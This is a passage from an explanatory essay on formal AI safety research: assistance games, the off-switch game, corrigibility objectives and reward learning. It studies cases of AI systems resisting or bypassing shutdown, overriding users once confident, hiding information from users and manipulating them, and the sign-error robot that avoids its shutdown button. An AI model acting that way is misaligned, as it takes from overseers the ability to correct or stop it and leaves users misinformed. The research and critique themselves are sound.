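In a follow-up, the researchers varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. The human did best as a teacher when the robot expected her to be good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the path she takes, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many preferences that would make the same path perfect.

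Russell concludes in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* that an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm "shouldn't expect" optimal behaviour from people. This is good advice if people teach when a robot is watching them. The experiment can't show that they do, because its teacher was a formula with the robot's learning method built in.

### A guarantee for machines that are still learning

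The 2016 theorems describe the optimal pair of policies, but not how a person and a robot who start without a common plan could arrive at it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, addresses this problem. According to the paper, earlier methods such as Malik's and the more recent AssistanceZero performed well in experiments, but nobody had an efficient learning algorithm with a proof of how well it would do.

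In one model, Anna and a robot play a repeated game with T rounds. In each round, Anna sees her preference θ for that round and acts. The robot sees her action but not θ, and then acts. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Anna's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the robot's policy assigns a reply to each of Anna's actions.

The measure of success is assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned).

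The best fixed pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most over the whole sequence of preferences. The learners aim for a share α of that total. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the learners earn at least that share.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this is possible for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. There is a pair of algorithms, one for the human and one for the assistant, that eventually earns at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Their running time grows only polynomially with the number of preferences, actions and rounds. How quickly they reach that level depends on whether the two players agreed on a code beforehand.

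| | No agreed code | Agreed code |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of regret | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| Regret per round after 10,000 rounds | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Regret per round after 100 million rounds | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The figures per round leave out constants, logarithms and the number of actions, which matter in practice. With three actions for each player and no code, the full bound is a constant times 9T^(3/4) log(3T) + 9√T. If that constant is 1, the bound is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing until about 15 billion rounds. With a code, the number of rounds is about 18 million. The algorithms may learn much faster, since these are upper limits on regret, and the researchers say the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on √T in every game, except in the constants and logarithms.

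#### Where the 63% comes from

There are far too many pairs of policies to check one by one. With ten possible preferences, and three actions each for Anna and the robot, there are already 3¹³ pairs, about 1.6 million. The proof first narrows the search by treating the robot's policy as a menu that lists one reply to each thing Anna might do. Once Anna knows the menu, she can pick the entry that best suits her preference, so it is enough to search for a good menu.

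A new entry adds less value to a long menu than to a short one, because Anna may already have something nearly as good. This property, called submodularity, makes good approximations possible. The algorithm first treats entries as divisible, say one-tenth coffee and nine-tenths tea, which makes the search easy. It then turns the fractions into a real menu by a random draw, which can lose some value. If each of ten entries independently has a one in ten chance of becoming the drink Anna wants, the chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With more entries and proportionally smaller chances, this approaches 1/e, about 37%, and the remaining 63% is the share in the theorem.

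The players also have to coordinate. Anna's algorithm runs the menu search on her preferences so far and plays her half of the latest result. The robot can't see the search, so it learns by trial and error which reply works best after each of her actions. It has to learn again whenever her algorithm switches to a new menu. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues limit these switches to roughly √T. A learner loses about √(T × p) when it has to keep up with p switches, which comes to T^(3/4) when p = √T.

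The robot does not have to relearn if it and Anna agree on a code. When the menu changes, Anna plays a random sequence of actions that they chose beforehand, then uses further actions to encode the new menu. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the opening sequence takes 17 rounds and the menu takes another 3, so Anna ignores her preferences for 20 rounds.

#### Why no efficient algorithm does better

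Suppose Anna can press one of k buttons, whose only effect is to signal to the robot. The robot can make many drinks, each of which suits some of her possible preferences. It sees only which button she pressed, so it can serve at most k different drinks. The best plan is to choose the k drinks that together suit as many preferences as possible.

Computer scientists call this problem maximum coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best answer. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". A learner that played every assistance game well would also solve maximum coverage well.

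The theorem holds "unless RP = NP". RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never returns a wrong yes and has a fixed chance of returning yes when that is the correct answer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if a fast learner could beat 63% with regret that stays manageable as the game grows, then every problem in NP would be in RP. Hardly any computer scientists believe that, although nobody has disproved it.

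The limit applies to an algorithm that must solve every possible game. Many games are easy, and a person can solve the paperclip game by hand. But a theorem that covers machines "however capable" can't assume the machine finds the best joint plan, because greater intelligence doesn't make an intractable problem tractable. This supports Russell's decision to compare a machine with the best its hardware allows rather than with perfection.

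### Does the 2026 theorem show that people are better off?

The theorem compares the learners with the best pair of policies, not with how the person would do without a robot, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot makes her better off. Suppose the best pair would earn 0.9 per round and Anna would earn 0.6 by herself. The theorem guarantees her only about 0.57 in the long run, so she could do worse with the robot. Redefining the reward so that having no robot counts as zero doesn't help, because harm would then be a negative reward, and the theorem requires every reward to be between 0 and 1.

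However, the theorem does not require a prior. It holds for every sequence of preferences that doesn't react to the players. The robot doesn't need a list of possible preferences, only its own available actions and the rewards it receives. If a company forgot about coffee drinkers, the omission would therefore not permanently prevent its robot from learning to help them. This is progress on the weakness discussed in the previous section, but the theorem relies on other assumptions instead of a prior.

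The most demanding assumption is that the human follows a prescribed algorithm. Anna has to remember all her past preferences, run the menu search on them and play her half of the answer, which no person does. The assistant has more flexibility, since without a code any learner that keeps up with changes well enough will do. Software could perhaps run the search for Anna, but it would have to know her preferences, which is the problem the robot was supposed to solve. The theorem does not cover what happens if she behaves differently, and people's actual behaviour raises difficulties far beyond teaching.

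In the 2026 game, the robot must also see the true reward after every round. In the 2016 game, its policy depends only on states and actions, so it has to infer from Anna's behaviour how well it is doing. A real system could only get a substitute for the true reward, such as a rating, and a machine that learns to maximise ratings has the wireheading problem. This problem can't arise in the 2026 model, because the reward is always correct and the robot can't tamper with it.

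The preferences can change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before play starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that they can't simply drop this condition. In one example, the robot earns 1 for naming Anna's current preference out of three, and Anna has only two signals. In any sequence, one preference comes up in at most a third of the rounds, so a pair of policies that ignored it would get at least two-thirds of the rounds right. But suppose an opponent chooses each preference after studying how the players have behaved so far. Because Anna and the robot randomise separately, the opponent can always find a preference that they will communicate correctly at most half the time. They therefore fall short of the best pair's full reward by at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round, however long they play. The same argument works against the 63% target once there are five preferences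 and four signals.

People's tastes don't change in order to defeat their robots, so this doesn't show that ordinary changes of mind would invalidate the guarantee. But a robot that influences what Anna wants would also violate the condition, and it might score better by making her easier to please.

Another limitation is that each round starts afresh, so the robot's actions have no lasting effects. The robot can learn by trial and error because an error loses at most one round's reward. A robot that tried out different medicines this way might kill the patient in the first round. The 2016 game does include lasting effects, through its transition rule, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list longer interactions of this kind as an open extension.

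### When a helpful assistant hides information

They also leave open the case where the assistant has private information. Real assistants usually do, because they read files and web pages that the user never opens. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) extend the assistance game so that each player sees only part of the world, and ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide something from her.

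They say that an action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same reward, but given her strictly more information. One signal gives strictly more information than another if you could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, for example by blacking out part of the first signal, but couldn't do the reverse.

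An optimal assistant sometimes reveals information the user didn't ask for. Suppose an assistant installs CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, on a machine that isn't keeping logs. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without logs, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns the logs on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns the logs on, which lets her see when it has failed. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, where earlier work had found an incentive to hide error messages.

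They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, but one that knows something the user doesn't may have to. In their second example, a user asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If six are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, she always succeeds. In every optimal solution of this game, the assistant hides something.

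This need not contradict the result that free evidence never makes a decision-maker worse off, because what the shorter list tells the user depends on what she knows. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible entries, the list tells her which versions will work, but if she doesn't know why entries are missing, it tells her less about what is available. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole, once the user knows it, doesn't interfere. They also prove that the assistant no longer needs to interfere if it can send her messages. That proof assumes that she understands the messages and that reading them takes no time or effort, and they doubt that either will always hold in practice.

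The assistant may also hide information to find out what the user wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors, and the assistant wants to know whether she would prefer one built around graphics chips. It can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. This works only because she chooses whatever looks best to her and doesn't use her choice to send a signal. The assistant could just ask, and it would lose this incentive to hide information if communication in both directions took no effort. But with many decisions to make, the questions would become a nuisance. Hiding information this way is harder to defend than the filtered list because the user believes something false about the machine she is choosing, unless she knows that the assistant sometimes does this.

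Human error gives the machine another motive. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people choose better options more often but not always, and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. For example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual identifies the right setting and gives its value. A short summary only identifies the right setting, so the user values it at the average, 4.

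| What the user reads | Her choice | Chance of choosing correctly | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 or 0 | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 or 0 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 or 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual averages (0.73 + 6.99) / 2 = 3.86, slightly less than the summary, so the optimal assistant gives her the summary. It has this incentive even if neither side has private information. The incentive depends entirely on the model of human error, because both texts are worth 4 if she makes no mistakes.

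To see how these motives trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing among five products, with 30,000 trials for each setting. A product's value was the sum of two random numbers, one visible to the user and the other sometimes visible to the assistant. The assistant could hide products from the user. When she chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five, in effect choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products did more harm because it kept her from using what she knew. When the assistant had no private information, every extra product it hid made the outcome worse. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant's private information increased.

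A proof that an assistant is optimal for the user doesn't imply that it tells her everything, and if she finds that something is missing, she can't tell from that alone whether the assistant is helping her. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For example, an assistant that removes incompatible versions from a list could add a line saying so, with a link to the full list.

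## When would such a machine let itself be switched off?

Anna's robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 to her if they are rubbish and −20 if her grandmother's letters are among them. The robot gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. As in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, it can take the box to the tip at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for Anna's decision.

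Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If Anna knows what is in the box and always decides in her own interest, she will stop the robot when the letters are there, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the robot should wait.

### The theorem

Write U for the action's value to the human, as before, and E for an average over the robot's beliefs. A rational human's decision gives her max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. If the robot waits, it expects

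E[max(U, 0)],

and the better of its other two choices gives it

max(E[U], 0).

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, which means that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This is an example of the rule that free evidence never makes a decision-maker worse off, with Anna's decision as the evidence. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of the average benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off (0.8 × 10 = 8) and the average harm it would risk by acting (0.2 × 20 = 4), so for the box of papers it is 4. The advantage is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also harm.

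The incentive depends on Anna's decision being linked to what is good for her. Suppose lightning trips the switch half the time, whatever is in the box. Waiting is then worth only half of 4, so the robot does better to disable the switch. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried adjusting a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell's group, the best they could achieve was a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The off-switch game improves on this because the robot treats a press as evidence about U.

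### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose Anna decides wrongly with probability e, whatever is in the box. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This beats the 4 from acting at once only if e is below one third.

The robot then watches Anna throw out several similar boxes and becomes 99% confident that this one is rubbish. Acting at once is now worth 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is Anna's error rate, so the robot waits only if e is below about 2%.

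| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if Anna never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use the model of human error from the previous section, in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability

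π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, Anna wrongly stops the robot 27% of the time when the papers are rubbish, but wrongly lets it go ahead only 12% of the time when the letters are there. A robot that is 80% confident still waits for her, since waiting is worth about 5.4 and acting 4. At 99% it doesn't, because waiting is worth about 7.2 and acting 9.7.

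If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term has to outweigh the second, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

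A robot that is certain whether stopping or going ahead is better waits for a human's decision only if the human never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model of human error. To such a robot, a fallible human's decision is a random mixture of stopping and going ahead, and the robot can't gain from the mixture because it already knows which is better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops two assumptions it describes as unrealistic, that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed and that human error takes one particular form, and finds that five statistics always determine the robot's choice. The theorem is conditional, a point made in the title of Sven Neth's article in *Philosophical Studies*, "Off-switching not guaranteed" (2025).

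### Fully updated deference

The table illustrates an objection called fully updated deference, usually credited to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The more the robot learns about Anna, the less it can learn from her decision. Once it has updated on all the evidence it expects to be useful, it acts on its best guess whether or not she objects.

The robot can reach this point while it is still uncertain. Suppose Anna has never opened the box either, and knows only that four out of five such boxes contain rubbish. The robot then learns nothing about the contents from her decision. It may stay 80% sure forever that the box contains rubbish, and if Anna tends to press the switch out of nervousness, it does better by bypassing her.

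The robot may also have other ways to learn. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. They write that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide. If Anna errs 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 6.8, while disabling the switch and then looking inside the box is worth 8. The robot could look inside and leave the switch working, but Anna might still stop it by mistake.

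In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used a simulation to measure how a robot's deference fades. In each round, a simulated human ordered the robot to take one of ten actions. The value of an action depended on ten features, and the robot didn't know how much the human cared about each. The human usually, but not always, gave good orders. The robot estimated the human's preferences from all her orders so far, then took the action that was best according to that estimate, even if she had ordered a different one.

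The robot earned more for the human than one that obeyed every order, and its advantage grew as it learned. It also became less obedient, until it followed her orders only when they were the best she could give. When the human was less rational, the robot took longer to learn from her but eventually gained more by ignoring her mistakes. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

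### Is the machine right to stop deferring?

Supporters of the programme can reply that this is how a good assistant should behave. Suppose the robot is 99% confident that the papers are rubbish, and Anna errs 5% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so if the 99% is accurate, having a veto leaves her about 0.3 worse off on average. Nobody wants a car to obey every passenger, either. Milli's group give the example of a child who accidentally turns on manual driving. Hadfield-Menell's group describe a car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and say it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

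This reply assumes that the robot's confidence is accurate. Suppose that only 80% of such boxes are rubbish. Acting at once is then worth 4 and waiting is worth 7.4, so ignoring Anna leaves her 3.4 worse off. She can't tell the overconfident robot from a well-calibrated one, because both report 99% confidence and both take the box to the tip over her objections. The overconfident robot should have waited, since Anna has the off switch in case the robot is wrong.

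Because the two losses are very unequal, Anna is better off with a robot that always waits if she thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that the robot is overconfident in this way. A robot that allowed for the same 8% chance in its own calculation would also wait, since its overall confidence would drop to about 97.4%, and at that level it tolerates an error rate of 5%. But it can only allow for errors that its designers thought to include.

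### Errors the machine can't see

Carey works through a case in which the error is a wrong sign in the reward function. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the robot values the risky option at 2 or 54. Because both values are above 1, it takes the risky option whatever the human advises. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the overall average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9 to that average, so the human does better without the robot.

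Adding a shutdown button after the first move does not change the outcome, because the faulty robot ignores it. The robot is uncertain about θ, in line with the theorem, but certain about the sign. Carey then tries several fixes.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to obey the button | The human can earn 0.9 on average |
| Same, but the robot can take a route that avoids the button | The faulty robot takes the other route |
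| Pay the robot a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when nothing is wrong, so it is worth 0 |
| Pay it exactly what it would have expected to earn by continuing | It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button costs it slightly, and avoids the button if that earns it slightly more |

The last repair, utility indifference, can easily fail because the robot might find a minor use for the button's parts.

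The theorems remain true because they assume that the robot has correct probabilities for the human's preferences, and the faulty robot's probabilities stay wrong. Carey argues that designers can't realistically include every possible error in the prior, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. A real system would rely on approximations, any of which might contain a bug.

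Milli and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the off-switch paper, accept much of this. When their simulated robot's model left out some of the features the human cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features along with the relevant ones, the robot was more obedient and still learned the right preferences. They conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complicated model. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can account for them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulation, this test helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

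The test catches only some errors. Carey describes a robot whose model of the world treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. The human always chooses the good action and the robot predicts this perfectly, so it passes the test. From then on it carries out the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to shut down. The small verified shutdown module that Carey prefers would help only if the machine had no reason to remove or avoid it, and the table of repairs shows how hard that is to arrange.

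### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption but keeps the others favourable: the human is rational, both sides want the same thing and asking carries no penalty.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

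| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. A user with version 1.0 expects −1 from letting the code run, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Users make the same decisions when asked, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal plan, so an assistant that is perfectly aligned with a perfectly rational user runs the code without asking her half the time.

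The off-switch theorem still holds in the special case where the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't, since it can then always wait without loss. The assistant never needs to wait if the user knows nothing that it doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. She can then infer from its waiting that it has the other kind, and block the one disastrous combination. The average rises from 1 to 1.33 while the assistant waits less. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send one more message, can also make it wait less.

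The assistant in these games does nothing against the user's interests, since the optimal plan is by definition the best one for her. Garber's group reply that a model's payoffs may not cover everything a person cares about, and that it is worrying if an assistant then avoids shutdown to maximise them. Some of the difficulty disappears if the assistant can communicate fully. In the file example, it could tell the user which code it has, and she would run the code only in the two cases where it works, for an average payoff of 2. But a real assistant may know far more than it can explain or than a user has time to read.

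### Human control and net benefit

These results concern when a helpful machine would choose to defer. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead require deference directly and ask what else has to be true for people to benefit. They consider a machine that receives one instruction, either to continue or to shut down. Their example is a chatbot built to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might manipulate a user into staying, or open a new window after she tells it to stop.

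They call a machine beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0, a neutral level chosen in advance. Later work calls this net human benefit. They prove that three conditions are enough for a machine to be beneficial in this sense.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Obedience | If the human asks the machine to shut down, it does, along with any other systems it has created |
| Vigilance | The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if the machine continues |
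| Caution | Shutting the machine down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0 |

The proof divides the situations the human might face into two groups. In some, she should expect to do better by shutting the machine down. Vigilance means that she asks, and obedience means that she gets the value of shutdown. In all the others, continuing is worth at least as much as shutting down, so she gets at least that value whichever she chooses. Averaged over both groups,

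E[U] ≥ E[U if the machine shuts down] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. Without it, a machine could make itself indispensable, and a vigilant human would then be right not to switch it off. A robot that threw out Anna's kettle so that she couldn't have coffee without it might fail this condition.

The proof doesn't use the robot's beliefs about Anna, so it covers an overconfident robot as long as it obeys. Vigilance doesn't require her to know what is in the box, only to judge correctly from what she does know. It also allows her to be too careful. Suppose she always stops the robot when the letters are there, but also stops it 60% of the time when the papers are rubbish. An obedient robot is then worth 3.2 to her, which is less than she could have had but still more than nothing. The robot in the off-switch game would bypass her, because it could get 4 by acting at once.

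The human instead has to supervise the machine constantly, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical. The machine also has to leave her vigilant, so whether it meets the conditions depends on who is using it. The conditions don't rule out all manipulation either. A machine could cure cancer and manipulate people into giving it more computing power, provided that the two together left them better off.

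As an alternative to supervision, they consider a machine that shuts down whenever a vigilant human would want it to, without being asked. To do this, the machine must know her values. One such machine in their chatbot example benefits the user even though she doesn't control it. It manipulates her, does the opposite of what she then says, and still shuts down at the right times.

### Five objectives in strict order

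Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to build obedience into the machine's objectives. He wants the machine to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. He starts from requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The machine should shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button, ensure that any systems it creates also obey, and otherwise carry out its task.

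He first argues that no single reward function can meet all these requirements in every environment where the machine can tamper with its own reward or earn reward in states that people consider catastrophic. He then gives the machine five separate objectives.

| Priority | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
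| 2 | Access to the switch | 0 if the switch remains as likely to work as before, less if that changes |
| 3 | Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if the machine's move leaves its ability to pursue a range of other goals unchanged, down to −1 if it doesn't |
| 5 | The task | Between −B and B |

The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. Because every score has a limit, large enough gaps between the weights prevent a lower priority from outweighing a higher one. Nayebi requires

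α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,
α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,
α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where c is the size of the smallest possible penalty for impact. If B and c are both 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three. The worst total the machine can get while waiting for approval is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, which means that it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task. The best total it can get without waiting is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So it waits.

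Nayebi proves that, in a game with one round, a machine that maximises this sum exactly will always wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep its impact as low as possible. It will do the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds no matter how often the human errs or what each side knows, so the machine doesn't become less deferential as it learns. But it also defers when it shouldn't, as it would by waiting for the toddler's approval.

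Corrigibility doesn't guarantee benefit. In an example from Nayebi's paper, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible machine takes the action and produces −2. To prove net benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

#### What if the machine is slightly wrong?

A real machine would have to learn these objectives, and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi measures two kinds of error. Model error is the largest gap between the learned total and the true one in any possible situation, and control error is how far the machine's behaviour falls short of the best available. In one round, the chance that the machine acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has more impact than necessary is at most

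(control error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three inequalities, after doubling the first two. For the weights above they are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 0.05 × 7/3, or about 12%. If the task is worth 0.5 on average when nothing fails, the human still gets at least 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.117, or about 0.32.

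This guarantee is useful because small errors produce only a small chance of failure. But the model error has to be small in every possible situation, not just on average. A machine that is badly wrong in one rare case has a large model error even if it is accurate almost everywhere else, and testing might never reveal that error. The machine's model is therefore still hard to check, even though it now covers only five objectives rather than everything a person might want.

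The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. The machine now maximises a discounted sum of its rewards, with γ as the discount as before. The proof has to make sure that future rewards can't tempt the machine to break a rule today, so it requires every margin to exceed

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ).

Nayebi says that suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/3 at best, and that designers would otherwise have to clip the rewards. Even 1/3 looks too high. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, while the margin for low impact is at most α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward two rounds away then counts for at most about 1% of its value, so the machine barely plans ahead.

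The error bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 1/3, ten rounds multiply it by about 29,500. Nayebi gives a separate bound on gradual loss of control, which he tracks with a meter from 0 to 1. If nothing else fails, this bound guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96%.

Nayebi's bound on net benefit over many rounds works only if the task is worth at least B, its maximum possible value, in every round without a failure. The machine would therefore need a perfect score every time and no errors. The bound is probably looser than it needs to be, since it allows for a switched-off machine also being worth B per round. If being off is worth 0, a similar argument should give a more useful result. All of this assumes that the machine and its successors keep the five objectives, because Nayebi also proves that no general method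 can check an arbitrary machine that someone has tampered with.

#### Would it ever reach the task?

A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work for a general audience, objected that a machine which maximises expected value may never act on its lower priorities. In a strict ranking, a lower priority only breaks exact ties. Suppose the first priority is to keep the off switch working for the next year. If one plan has a 99.99991% chance of doing this and another has a 99.99990% chance, the machine must choose the first, even if the second is far better for the task. Exact ties are rare when the future is uncertain, so the machine would spend all its effort on tiny increases in the chance that the switch keeps working. The commenter thought it could avoid this only by looking a very short way ahead, where it can be certain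 of the outcome.

Nayebi replied that his first four objectives each measure a single step. The machine gets the maximum deference score in a round by waiting, so predictions about the future can't raise it. The low-impact score compares one move with doing nothing. Only the task, which ranks last among the objectives, requires the machine to look far ahead.

This answers the objection for a single round, where many messages and plans can tie on the first four objectives, so the machine chooses among them by how well they do the task. The reply is less complete over many rounds, because the sum the machine maximises includes its future scores for deference as well as today's. The machine could therefore gain by acting without approval now if that secured enough approvals later. The proof rules this out only by giving the future very little weight, and a machine that can't look ahead isn't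 much use for a long task. The commenter accepted that the formal scheme does what Nayebi wants, and saw the remaining challenge as getting an actual AI to be short-sighted about the first four objectives.

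## Can a machine learn what people want from what they do?

In the assistance game, the robot starts with a prior over Anna's preferences and learns more about them by watching her. The theorems about that game assume that her behaviour contains enough information to determine her preferences. Preferences are identifiable from behaviour if unlimited data would single out one reward function, but in general they aren't identifiable. Many reward functions fit the behaviour of even a perfectly rational person, and if nobody knows how rational a person is, her behaviour also fits the opposite of her real preferences.

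### Many reward functions fit a rational person

Suppose Anna is perfectly rational and always makes coffee instead of tea. Her choice fits coffee being worth 10 to her and tea 4, but it also fits coffee being worth 5 and tea 4.9. Multiplying all her rewards by 5 wouldn't change her behaviour. Martin points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward explains any behaviour, because no choice is then a mistake. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal.

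In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Russell, worked out the same kind of set for many other sources of data. Two of the changes they describe are easy to illustrate with a kitchen example.

Potential shaping changes rewards without changing which choices are best. It gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount. Suppose that coffee is worth 10 to Anna, that she needs one step to boil the kettle and another to make the coffee, and that γ is 0.9. From a cold kettle, making coffee is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 when the kettle is hot and 0 otherwise, boiling the kettle earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and making the coffee earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Along any path, the added terms cancel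 except for one that depends only on where Anna starts. Her choices therefore stay the same, and a robot watching them can't tell whether she likes hot kettles for their own sake.

The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose Anna's kettle boils nine times in ten and otherwise blows a fuse. If boiling is worth 10 to her and a blown fuse 0, switching the kettle on is worth 9 on average. If boiling is worth 0 and a blown fuse 90, the average is still 9, so she behaves the same way.

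All these reward functions recommend the same actions in Anna's present kitchen, so the differences between them matter only when something changes. Suppose a robot that has learned to value blown fuses at 90 has to choose between Anna's kettle and one that fails half the time. It will pick the worse kettle, which it values at 45. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has different effects where the robot learned and where it works, its learned reward for that action could be anything. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Watching people in several environments helps, since someone who avoids unreliable kettles in a shop probably doesn't enjoy blown fuses.

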